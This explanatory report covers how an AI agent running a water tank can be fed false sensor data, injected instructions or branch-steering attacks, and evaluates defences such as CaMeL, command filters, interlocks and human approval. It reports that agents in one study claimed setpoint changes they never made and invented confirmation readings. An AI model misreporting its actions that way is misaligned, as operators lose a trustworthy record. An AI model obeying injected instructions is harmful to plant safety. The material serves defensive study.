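Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) and found that they do not achieve the security goals C2PA claims. The underlying cryptography is well tested, but the faults are in how the specification uses it and how validators apply the rules.

One fault is that the signed data does not refer to the time stamp. The signature protects the picture and the time stamp protects the signature, but an attacker can replace the time stamp without invalidating the signature. At the tank, this could make yesterday's picture look current. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend putting the time inside the signed data. The agent's host could also send the camera a fresh random number with each request and require the camera to sign it with the picture, because a picture signed yesterday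 would not contain today's number.

Another fault is that C2PA does not require validators to check whether the issuing authority has revoked a certificate. An attacker may therefore be able to keep using a stolen key after its owner has reported the theft.

Signatures may also leave part of a file unprotected. The specification lets a camera exclude some data from the hash, so that people can later remove private details such as their location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

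Old evidence can also become impossible to verify. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A plant that keeps signed pictures for accident investigations would have to plan for certificates expiring.

C2PA runs a certification programme for cameras, validators and other products. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes the programme as verifying that products conform to the specification. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, however, certification relies largely on suppliers' own reports, and nobody examines the product's source code. They add that C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification but addressed none of their concerns in version 2.4. A plant can set stricter rules in its own validator without waiting for the specification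 to improve.

### When a genuine device signs something false

Even a perfect validator would accept a false picture signed by a camera with a valid key. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports two experiments by Adam Horshack, who exploited a flaw in one of the Nikon Z6 III's shooting modes. He first got the camera to sign a photograph of a screenshot, and later got it to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

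Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later tested the signed AI image, one validator reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

Nikon can fix a flaw in a camera's software, but it can't stop someone from pointing the camera at a screen. *Origin Lens* (2026) calls screen capture the "analog hole" in cryptographic provenance. At the tank, a picture of a photograph would still carry a valid signature. A level sensor has the same weakness. If someone changes its calibration so that it reads half a metre low, it will sign a reading of 3.5 m when the water is at 4.0 m.

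Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that the link between a camera's image sensor and its processor usually has neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker with access to the inside of the camera can use commercially available hardware to feed fabricated video into this link, and the processor will sign it as if it came from the sensor.

Jang proposes moving the protection closer to the sensor. The sensor and processor would first prove their identities to each other. The sensor would then encrypt each frame and add an authentication code and a sequence number, so that the processor could detect altered or repeated frames. A protected area of the processor, which the main operating system can't reach, would check the frames and sign the finished picture. Keeping the signing key there matters because the security company ElcomSoft has extracted such keys from Canon and Nikon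 camera firmware.

Part of this design already exists as a standard. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for connections inside devices, developed a similar framework mainly for car cameras, where a false picture could affect driving. One version only detects changes to the data, while another can also encrypt it. The framework protects the data up to the car's computer, but Jang's design also produces a signed file that outsiders can check.

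The protection Jang describes starts at the sensor. It shows that light reached this sensor and that nobody altered the data afterwards, but the light could have come from a photograph of a half-empty tank, so the result is not an unbreakable link to reality, as Jang calls it.

### Physical watermarking

Many sensors in existing plants can't sign their data, and a compromised sensor can sign an old reading as if it were new. Physical watermarking can expose such replays by making small random changes to commands and checking the sensor readings for their effects, as long as the changes are secret. This watermark passes through the physical process, unlike a digital watermark, which is hidden in a file.

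Suppose the PLC tosses a virtual coin each minute and either adds 5 litres a second to the inflow or subtracts the same amount. Over a minute, 5 litres a second is 300 litres, which raises or lowers the water by 6 mm. Let s be +1 when the PLC adds water and −1 when it subtracts. Let y be the measured change in level, less the change that the normal flows would produce. After n minutes, the PLC calculates

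score = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) ÷ n.

With live readings, y is about +6 mm when s is +1 and −6 mm when s is −1, so every product, and therefore the score, is about 6 mm. Yesterday's recording reflects yesterday's coin tosses, which match today's only by chance, so positive and negative products tend to cancel and the score is close to zero. The PLC could raise an alarm whenever the score is below 3 mm.

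How long the PLC takes to detect a replay depends on sensor noise. I calculated the error rates for a simplified tank, assuming random errors in the measured changes with a standard deviation of 6 mm. After eight minutes, the PLC would miss 16% of replays and raise a false alarm for 8% of genuine sequences. After an hour, it would miss 0.3% and raise a false alarm for about 0.005%. By these calculations, this variation is too weak to stop an attack that fills the tank to its high limit in eight minutes.

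A larger variation would give clearer results but disturb the process more. If nothing corrected the level, an hour of random variations of 5 litres a second would typically move it by 6 mm × √60, or about 4.6 cm, almost a tenth of the 0.5 m margin. Variations of 10 litres a second would double the movement. The valve would also change position about 720 times a day even when demand was constant, which adds wear. The disturbance and wear would continue whether or not anyone attacked the plant.

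The table shows which false readings the test would detect.

| Readings the PLC receives | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 6 mm | Passes |
| A recording from yesterday | 0 mm | Raises an alarm |
| Live readings with a constant 0.5 m subtracted | 6 mm | Passes |
| Live readings lowered by a further 1 mm each minute | About 6 mm | Passes |
| Yesterday's recording with the expected response added | 6 mm | Passes |

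The constant error and the slow drift pass the physical watermarking check because the false readings still rise and fall with the true level. Physical watermarking is therefore not a general defence against false data injection. Sensor signatures would detect both changes if the data server made them, but not if the sensor itself did.

To produce the last row, the attacker must know the secret variation. An attacker who has compromised a server that carries both the commands and the readings could read the variation in the commands and add its effect to the readings. The PLC should therefore add the variation after the command has passed through the server. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the PLC. The early version of Stuxnet ran inside the plant's controllers and could have read any variation they generated, so separate equipment would have had to create the variation and check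 for it. An attacker who can predict the coin tosses, for example because the PLC uses a weak random-number generator, can also pass the test.

### Matching the hum of the power grid

Electric network frequency (ENF) analysis uses a signal already present in the surroundings, the slight rise and fall of mains frequency as electricity supply and demand change. In the United States, the frequency usually stays within about 0.02 Hz of 60 Hz. The pattern of changes is nearly the same across a synchronous grid and leaves traces in many sound and video recordings, such as a faint hum.

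To date a recording, software measures the frequency of its mains hum from moment to moment and compares it with a reference record of the grid. If an operator's voice message was supposedly recorded at six in the evening but its hum matches the record for six that morning, someone has probably replayed an old message. A newly synthesised voice has no matching hum unless the attacker adds one or records the voice near mains equipment.

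*ANCHOR-Grid* (Hatami, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to sensor data from a power grid, to protect the digital twins of equipment such as substations. Each device measures the mains frequency once a second, typically for ten seconds. It attaches these values to its data packet, along with a signature made from hashes of the message and the frequency values.

The server then compares the ten values with its own measurements for the same period. It calculates the Pearson correlation,

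ρ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the two sets of values, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 if the two patterns have exactly the same shape and around 0 if they are unrelated. The server accepts the packet if ρ is at least 0.8 and the signature matches the message.

This differs from dating a voice message, where the microphone records the hum together with the speech, making the two hard to separate. A water-level reading has no hum, and the device attaches the frequency values to it. A match therefore suggests that the frequency values are current, but not that the reading is correct.

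Ten values is also a small sample for this comparison. Correlation ignores the average frequency and the size of the changes, so any two periods in which the frequency rises at a constant rate have a correlation of 1, even if they come from different days.

### What the ANCHOR-Grid tests measured

The researchers built a small device to record the mains frequency, using a Raspberry Pi and a circuit that reduced the voltage to a safe level. The grid was virtual. They modelled a substation, solar panels, wind turbines, drones and a small factory in Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine.

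For the attack tests, the researchers generated frequency data and created genuine and forged packets. The simulated attacker knew the system's keys but not the frequency values for each message. Some forged packets contained altered messages, such as the original text reversed. The paper calls these deepfakes but doesn't show that a generative model produced them. In other tests, the attacker reused old frequency values, or the researchers added noise and network faults.

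The table gives the detection rates and, where the paper reports them, the false-positive rates. The last column assumes one independent check a second.

| Condition | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forged packet per 500 genuine ones | 99.8% | 0.2% | 173 |
| 1 forged packet per 50 genuine ones | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1,296 |
| Frequency values replayed after 5 seconds | 94% | – | – |
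| Frequency values replayed after 120 seconds | 98.5% | – | – |
| 5% noise | 96.5% | – | – |
| 20% noise | 88% | – | – |
| Network delay under 5 ms | 99.9% | 0.1% | 86 |
| Network delay of 200 ms | 95% | – | – |
| 5% of packets lost | 90% | 3% | 2,592 |
| Large variations in delay | 88% | 4% | 3,456 |

The survey by Hatami and colleagues, which has the same first author, repeats the main figures as evidence that the method is practical. But at about one packet a second, even the 0.2% rate would produce a false alarm about every eight minutes, and real attacks would be much rarer than one packet in 500. If the tank's software checked one packet a minute, the two rates from the forged-packet tests would produce about three and 22 false alarms a day.

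Several of the paper's figures also conflict. With 500 genuine packets for each forged one, a false-positive rate of 0.2% produces one false alarm for every attack. About half of the alarms would be correct, yet the paper reports a precision, or share of correct alarms, of 99.8%. It also states that the correlation for replayed values never exceeded 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 would have caught every replay, not 94% or 98.5%. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the overall pattern, which is still plausible because values replayed after five seconds overlap with half of the ten-second period and should be harder to detect.

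According to the survey, ANCHOR-Grid did not include a language-model agent or any MCP tool. Its results don't show whether an agent would make better decisions with this check. The survey also classes the method as monitoring over seconds rather than protection that must act within milliseconds. The tank agent's one-minute cycle leaves enough time to collect ten seconds of frequency data.

### Can an attacker copy the grid's frequency?

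An attacker with a measuring device and a wall socket anywhere on the same grid could record the current ENF values and attach them to a false reading. Hatami, Qu and colleagues show matching measurements taken at the same time in two cities 180 miles apart. According to the survey, attackers can't forge ENF at will without controlling large parts of the grid, but they would need that much control only to change the grid's frequency.

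The delay might not expose the attacker, because the system is meant to tolerate network delays of 200 milliseconds. It would have difficulty distinguishing a forged packet that arrived that late from a genuine one on a slow connection. ANCHOR-Grid also keeps past frequency signatures on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. This helps to detect old values, but the attacker's values would be new.

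Hatami, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can measure the frequency, and say that a unique identifier for each device adds protection. In their tests, however, the attacker already had the keys and lacked only the frequency values. An attacker who also had a live recording of the frequency would have almost everything needed to create a packet that passes. If the keys are secret, the signature can stop an attacker who has the recording, but that protection comes from ordinary cryptography. The experiments did not include an attacker with a live recording, so they don't support the claim that ENF is hard to forge.

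A compromised device at the plant could measure the genuine frequency itself, without a separate recorder, then attach it to a false level and sign the packet with its own key.

According to the survey, variations in mains voltage are another possible fingerprint and can identify a location more precisely. An attacker might then have to record near the plant instead of anywhere on the grid. That would exclude some attackers, but not someone who controls a computer on the site.

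Forging the hum in an old voice recording takes more work than adding hum to synthetic speech, because the attacker has to remove the original hum before adding the current one. Mains hum also contains multiples of the basic frequency, and a detector could check that they all vary together, but a careful attacker could replace those too.

For the tank, matching the hum would be most useful for checking longer voice messages and sound from surveillance cameras. The method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so an operator's three-second request for more inflow would be too short.

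## What limits the damage once the agent has been misled?

No detector or signature catches every false input, so engineers also have to plan for an agent that has already accepted one. In the earlier example, the tank holds 4.0 m of water but all three level sensors report 3.5 m, so the agent asks to raise the inflow from 40 to 90 litres a second while demand stays at 40. The outcome depends on the agent's permissions, any checks between the agent and the valve, and equipment that works independently of the agent and those checks.

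### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each program or person has only the permissions its current task requires. For the tank agent, a permission can name a single tool, a range of values and an expiry time, such as "set the inflow between 20 and 80 litres a second until the end of this shift". In the design by Chepuri and Srivastava, permissions also change as the task progresses, so a delivery robot may lose the right to an action once it has delivered its package.

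Narrow permissions keep a misled agent away from equipment it doesn't need. But an agent that controls the inflow must be able to change it, and an attacker can exploit that permission with a false level reading.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Willison proposed a dual-model design in 2023. One language model, the planner, reads only trusted instructions and decides which tools to call. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025) adds checks on the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy allows or denies each tool call based on its arguments and their labels.

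At the tank, the program might use the quarantined model to find which sensors the maintenance log lists as faulty, average the others, and raise the inflow if the result is below 3.9 m. If an attacker writes "open the valve fully" in the log, only the quarantined model reads it. The program uses that model's output as a list of sensors and has no step for opening the valve fully, so the instruction has no effect. But a false note that sensor 2 is faulty would still make the program ignore that sensor.

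In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in teams of agents. They took office, banking, messaging and travel tasks from an existing benchmark and divided the tools among specialised agents, with another agent assigning the work. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each.

| Arrangement | Average attack success rate | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other three models |
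|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% | 0% to 2.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL, with instructions and data kept apart between agents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two models account for almost all the improvement. GPT-5.5 followed none of the injected instructions even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL would protect it from stronger attacks.

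When each agent used CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent both ignored the instruction. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by passing instructions and data through separate channels, so the third agent's planner never reads the data.

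In tests on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels reduced it further, by 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. One cause of the lower success rate is that the planner has to write its program before it receives any tool results, so the program must fit their format and allow for every outcome. An ordinary agent can change its plan after an unexpected result.

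How much CaMeL reduces performance appears to depend on the tasks, because *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on the original benchmark as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not run attacks on the industrial tasks. They also switched off CaMeL's data policies, so their results concern only the separation of plan and data.

### A false reading can still choose the action

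A useful plan contains branches, such as "if the level is below 3.9 m, raise the inflow". Untrusted data can't add a branch, but it can determine which one the program takes. Researchers use the term "branch steering" for deliberately exploiting this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can lead the agent down a dangerous branch of a valid plan. These agents need plans with many branches, about 40 on average in the most thorough version, compared with about four for the benchmark tasks on which earlier researchers had tested CaMeL.

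*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that, on 101 tasks, such attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against dual-model ones, so the dual-model design barely helped. The paper's defence, COBRA, limits in advance the values and destinations that each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to zero and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness, though on a benchmark by the same researchers.

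Limits of this kind suit the tank because they slow the overfilling. If the branch that refills the tank isn't allowed to set the inflow above 60 litres a second, the surplus is at most 20 litres a second, and the water takes about 21 minutes to reach the high limit instead of eight. But limiting the inflow doesn't correct the false reading, so the agent still adds water to a tank that needs none.

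Source labels don't correct a false sensor reading either. A policy for the tank has to let the level sensors influence the inflow, since that is their purpose. In the household simulations by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the attacker changed only records that the compromised component was normally authorised to write. A false value of 3.5 m could be correctly labelled "level sensor", arrive through the right channel and satisfy every rule about what each source may influence. To stop the resulting command, the plant has to check it against the equipment's limits and the true state of the water.

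### Checking the command

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS Institute's 2026 survey report, recommends checking setpoints from an AI against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with operators' input. According to Help Net Security, he would also add checks between the AI and the controller. These checks would reject values outside equipment limits, cap how fast values can change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. A person would have to sign off on safety-related changes. The rate cap is needed because even an acceptable setpoint can trigger a shutdown if the process can't absorb the change quickly enough.

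Suppose the tank's pump can deliver 100 litres a second, the normal range is 20 to 80, and the inflow may rise by at most 10 litres a second each minute. Another rule, which depends on the state of the process, rejects any inflow that would raise the water above 4.4 m within five minutes. The float switch stops the pump at 4.5 m. The table shows how each check alone would handle the request for 90 litres a second.

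| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment limit | 90 with the maximum of 100 | Passes |
| Rate cap | A rise of 50 with 10 a minute | Slows the change, so the water reaches 4.5 m after 620 seconds instead of 500 |
| Normal range | 90 with the upper end of 80 | Flags the request for a person |
| Predicted level, from the compromised sensors | 3.8 m with 4.4 m | Passes |
| Predicted level, from an independent gauge | 4.3 m with 4.4 m, and 4.42 m two minutes later | Stops the surplus when the water is at 4.12 m |
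| Float switch | The true level with 4.5 m | Stops the pump at 4.5 m |

An attacker could avoid the flag by lowering the readings less, so that the agent asked for 80 litres a second. The surplus of 40 litres a second would then fill the tank to its high limit in just over ten minutes.

The predicted-level rule works only if the software keeps applying it while the command is in force. When the command is requested, even the correct level of 4.0 m gives a safe prediction. The prediction becomes unsafe only after the water has risen, so software that checks only new commands will miss it.

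A limit check that reads the compromised sensors may never trigger. The agent stops adding water when the sensors report 4.0 m, so a check set to trigger at 4.5 m never does. If the attacker subtracts a metre from every reading, the agent will hold the water at 5.0 m, provided the walls are that high, while the check still receives readings of 4.0 m. The check fails because it uses the same sensor readings as the agent, even if its software is correct and runs on a separate computer.

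### Fallback controllers and interlocks

When a check rejects a command, something still has to control the process. In runtime assurance, engineers pair a capable but uncertified controller with a simpler, verified one. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes how the system switches to the verified controller whenever safety is at risk. At the tank, the fallback could be a fixed program that sets the inflow equal to the measured outflow. Even if that measurement were 2% too high, the water would take more than eight hours to rise half a metre at a demand of 40 litres a second.

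The fallback has to take over early enough to work. If the valve needs two minutes to reduce the inflow steadily from 90 to 40, another 3 cubic metres of surplus water will enter and raise the level by 6 cm. The fallback must therefore take over before the water reaches 4.44 m.

A control barrier function avoids an abrupt switch by tightening the limit as the danger gets closer. For the tank, the rule could be

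rate of rise ≤ α × (4.5 m − level).

With α at 0.001 per second, the filter lets the water rise by at most 0.5 mm a second at 4.0 m, which allows a surplus of 25 litres a second. It would therefore reduce the agent's request from 90 litres a second to 65. At 4.4 m it would allow a surplus of 5 litres a second, and at 4.5 m none. Huang and colleagues say such functions guarantee that a system stays within a safe set of states, but the guarantee depends on knowing the state. With a false reading of 3.5 m, the same formula allows a surplus of 50 litres a second, and the request for 90 passes unchanged.

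A safety interlock is a device or fixed rule, independent of the agent, that blocks or stops a dangerous action. The tank's float switch is an interlock because the water moves it directly, and it cuts the pump's power without any message from the agent, the data server or the PLC. Feng and colleagues recommend combining hardware safeguards with runtime assurance, because text filters don't check whether an action stays within a machine's physical limits. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners also asks operators to build in failsafe systems, according to SecurityWeek.

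An interlock protects only against the hazard its designer chose. The float switch prevents an overflow, but if false high readings make the agent cut the inflow, the switch won't stop the tank from emptying. Catching that would require a low-level alarm with its own sensor. The float switch also doesn't react if an attacker gets the agent to hold the water at 4.4 m.

### A command filter on a real plant

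Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language models change setpoints on a working air-handling plant of the kind that supplies dry air to industrial rooms. Every command went through fixed software, which first checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then applied limits on the size of each step, on hourly and cumulative changes, and on the time between changes. Accepted commands went to the plant, and the software read the value back and logged it.

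In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands to this layer and it refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. The agents hadn't been told which setpoint they could use, so many of the refusals reflect ordinary trial and error. They still brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 runs, which shows that an agent can be useful on real equipment under a strict filter. Nobody attacked the agents or falsified their readings, so the runs didn't test how well the filter would contain a deceived agent.

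The cumulative limit also works differently at the two plants. In the air-handling plant, each degree added to the supply-air setpoint warms the test chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and then the temperature settles. A cumulative limit of 3 °C therefore restricts the chamber's rise to about half a degree. The water level in a tank doesn't settle. Even if the agent could add only 10 litres a second to the inflow in total, the surplus would accumulate and the level would reach the high limit after 42 minutes. Engineers can therefore use setpoint limits to bound the outcome in a process that settles, but the limits only delay the outcome in a process that accumulates.

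### Checking plans before a robot moves

Guards for robots often have to judge whole sequences of actions. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), starts with general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a language model turns these rules into formal logic for the current scene, and ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. The paper adds that RoboGuard checks plans only before execution, so it can't intervene if conditions change while the robot is moving.

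*ProbGuard* (2025) learns how the system usually behaves and estimates during execution whether the current course will lead to an unsafe state, such as a stove left on too long while the robot is away. It reports that unsafe outcomes fell from 40.63% to 2.60% for a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The forecast depends on the reported state, so a false report that the stove was off could lead *ProbGuard* to predict no danger.

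*LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into software checks that depend on the contents of each vessel. In its example, the software blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach. The same robot arm movement would be harmless with two bottles of water, so a filter that checked only movements couldn't distinguish the two transfers. But if someone has mislabelled a bottle, the software may allow a dangerous mixture.

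For power grids, *SiLR* (2026) assumes that the language model is compromised and simulates each proposed action before sending it. It compares violations on each part of the network, so an action can't make one overload worse to remove another. Grid-Agent, an earlier system, instead reverses an action unless it resolves violations without creating new ones. That is harmless in a simulation, but on real equipment the action may already have caused damage that reversing it can't undo.

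### Safe but unauthorised

None of these guards is designed to stop a harmless action that nobody requested. Chepuri and Srivastava designed AuthGuard-R to do this. An operator first confirms and signs a structured mission, which lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, numerical limits and time window. Software then converts each of the planner's proposals into a standard form and rejects it if a protected field is missing or ambiguous. One gate checks the converted proposal against the signed mission, and a second checks it against physical safety rules. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

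At the tank, the authorisation gate would therefore reject an unrequested change of target from 4.0 m to 4.4 m. A legitimate change needs a new signature, which a sign, a log entry or the model's own explanation can't provide.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions that they had written to satisfy the safety rules. As intended, the safety gate alone accepted all 11, while the two gates together rejected them all. The two gates also accepted all seven legitimate actions, but seven is too few to show that false refusals are rare, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 35%.

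In the trials with Claude and Qwen described earlier, the authorisation gate rejected all 109 actions that the models proposed outside their missions.

| Model | Attack | Trials in which the model proposed a violation | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed text | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed text | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |

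The 109 rejections show that the gate handled the kinds of violation the models produced, but they aren't equivalent to 109 independent trials of a detector, because the gate is a fixed program. Neither model tried to use a tool outside its mission, so only the hand-written test covers that case. No simulator or robot carried out the accepted actions.

The proofs don't cover mistakes in the mission itself, because the gate enforces the mission as written. In one early failure, the gate let a robot return to base because the mission omitted the condition that its battery be low. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

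Both gates can still fail when readings are false, because both rely on a trusted estimate of the current state. Chepuri and Srivastava give an example in which a robot's software reports that it is in Room 101 when it is in Room 103.

The position of the gates matters as much as their rules. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) cites three classic requirements for software that controls access: it must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. AuthGuard-R's core has about 1,800 lines of code, which a team could review line by line, unlike the weights of a language model. To meet the first requirement at the tank, the plant has to block every route to the PLC that bypasses the gate, including the one the agent would use if the gate crashed.

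### Attackers who adapt

As with deepfake detectors, a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says defensive prompts and additional training give no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's score of zero because, in a large adaptive test they cite, some attacks succeeded against each leading model examined.

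RoboGuard appears fairly robust to attackers who know more about it. Unsafe behaviour rose only from 2.5% when the attacker could observe just the guard's inputs and outputs to 5.2% when the attacker had full access to its internal state. But the rate still doubled, and a robot that works all day gives an attacker many chances.

Automatic adaptation doesn't always produce a stronger attack. In the AuthGuard-R tests, adaptive attacks on Qwen succeeded less often than the fixed text, perhaps because another copy of the same small model was writing them. Against Claude, adaptive attacks were barely more successful overall, but they caused two kinds of violation that the fixed text never had. A low success rate from a weak automatic attacker is therefore poor evidence of safety.

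Numerical limits fail differently because no wording can get a value of 90 past a maximum of 80. An attacker instead has to find harmful commands that the limits allow, or falsify the state the limits depend on. A useful test of the tank's checks would give the attacker the full list of limits and control of the level sensors, then measure how high the water rose.

### What a human approver can add

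Hoffman's last check, a person's approval, adds little if the person relies on the same false reading as the agent. The agent's own account may be even less reliable. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours, but reported five changes and invented confirmation readings for four of them. Joo and Kim conclude that the filter's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

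AuthGuard-R can require one, two or more approvals depending on the risk, and it ties each approval to a specific action. This protects against a single careless or dishonest approver, but two operators who look at the same false reading can both approve the same mistake in good faith, so at the tank, one of them should read the independent gauge.

Too many approval requests also weaken the check. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each of the tank agent's 1,440 daily cycles would need 12 hours a day. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that operators who want fewer prompts may turn the control down. Approval is more practical for rare requests, such as an inflow above the normal range, if automatic checks handle the rest.

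The approver also needs time, and how much is available depends on what happens while the request is pending. If the higher inflow starts at once, the operator has about eight minutes to object. If the PLC keeps the old inflow until someone approves the change, the false reading does not raise the water level. The delay would do little harm even if the shortage were real, because a tank holding 3.5 m of water would take almost two and a half hours to empty with demand 20 litres a second above the inflow. A protective relay with a 4-millisecond cycle leaves no time for approval, so engineers have to approve its limits in advance.

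## How are the defences meant to be combined, and has the combination been tested?

Every defence described so far misses some attacks, and each one takes money or time or raises false alarms. A plant can't install them all, so its engineers have to choose a combination. Hatami and colleagues propose SENTINEL as a method for choosing one. Engineers who follow it start by describing the plant and end with layers of defence that they keep under review.

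### SENTINEL's six phases

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | The plant's timing, computing resources, outside connections and hazards | Requirements, such as the longest acceptable delay and the acceptable risk |
| 2. Profile the threats | The requirements and a map of the places where false information can enter | A register of threats in order of priority |
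| 3. Select defences | The high-priority threats and a catalogue of defences | A shortlist for each threat |
| 4. Design the layers | The shortlists | An architecture with four tiers |
| 5. Validate and plan | The architecture and attack scenarios from the register | Tested settings, a staged rollout and a way to switch defences off quickly |
| 6. Monitor and adapt | Records from the working system and news of new attacks | Adjusted settings, extra defences or a new design |

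Designers of a new plant go through the phases in order. At an existing plant, engineers can use them to look for gaps, or for expensive defences against threats that hardly matter there.

For the tank, the first phase would establish how quickly a defence must respond. The water can reach the high limit in 500 seconds, but the valve takes time to close, so the response has to start within 440 seconds.

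In the second phase, the engineers would rank false readings from all three level sensors near the top of the register, because they can keep the agent adding water until the tank overflows.

The sixth phase reopens the analysis when a detector becomes less accurate, a new kind of attack appears, an incident exposes a gap or the plant changes. For example, a new pump delivering 150 litres a second could create a surplus of 110 litres a second. The water would then reach the high limit in 227 seconds, and a defence that was fast enough for the old pump might be too slow.

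### Ruling out defences before comparing their accuracy

In the third phase, the engineers judge each defence by its effectiveness, computing needs, ease of integration, operating burden, effect on privacy and cost. They first discard any defence that breaks a hard constraint, then rank the rest by a score that reflects the plant's priorities. Hatami and colleagues describe this score in words, without a formula or weights, so two teams could rank the same defences differently. The discarding step is easier to repeat because it depends on quantities that a plant can measure.

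Time is one of the quantities that determine whether a defence is usable. Physical watermarking is too slow to defend against a fast overflow, however accurate its test becomes after an hour. Calling the operator might take three minutes, which is fast enough for the tank but too slow for a protective relay.

Limited computing power can also rule out a defence. FreqMamba, the small image detector, processes 172 frames a second. It could easily check the tank's one picture a minute, but a site with ten cameras at 25 frames a second would produce 250. That site would need more hardware or have to check only some of the frames.

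The third constraint is false alarms. The tank agent makes 10,080 checks a week. If the operators will tolerate one needless shutdown a week, the false-positive rate can't exceed about 0.01%. The lowest rate reported for ANCHOR-Grid, which compares mains-frequency measurements, was 0.1%, which would mean about ten false alarms a week here. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of genuine ones. They warn that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further human error.

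A defence that fails one of these tests may still be useful in another role. An alarm from ANCHOR-Grid shouldn't stop the pump, but it could prompt the agent to request a second reading. Physical watermarking could detect a replay attack that hides a slow change in the water level.

### Four tiers at the tank

The perimeter tier rejects bad inputs before they reach the agent. The detection tier looks for forgeries among the remaining inputs, with quick checks close to the equipment and slower ones on larger computers. The response tier sets out what happens after an alarm, from alerting a person to disconnecting the agent from the machinery. The adaptation tier tracks how well the defences work and updates them.

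The table applies these tiers to the tank, using defences from earlier sections.

| Tier | Defence | What it assumes | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Signed readings from each level sensor | The keys are secret and the sensors measure correctly | The data server changes a reading |
| Perimeter | Pinned tool definitions | The approved text was harmless | A supplier later adds hidden instructions |
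| Detection | Comparison with an independent gauge | The attacker can't also falsify the gauge | All three sensors report the same false level |
| Detection | Call back to the operator after an unusual voice request | The number comes from the plant's own list | Someone clones the operator's voice |
| Response | A gate in front of the PLC that can hand control to a fixed program | Every command passes through the gate, and the flow meters are accurate | The agent requests a harmful inflow |
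| Adaptation | A monthly test with a false reading | The test resembles a real attack | A defence has stopped working unnoticed |
| Outside the tiers | Float switch | It works and has its own wiring | The water reaches 4.5 m for any reason |

The survey's description of the four tiers includes no safeguard like the float switch, which stops the pump whether or not anyone has detected an attack. An engineer who planned only from the tiers could overlook such a safeguard.

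Some of these defences also share components. Gaire and colleagues describe the host as the part of MCP that enforces policy. At the tank, the host checks both the sensor signatures and the pinned definitions, so an attacker who takes over the host defeats both checks.

### When a second layer adds protection

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The share that succeeds is

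share missed by the first check × share of those that the second also misses.

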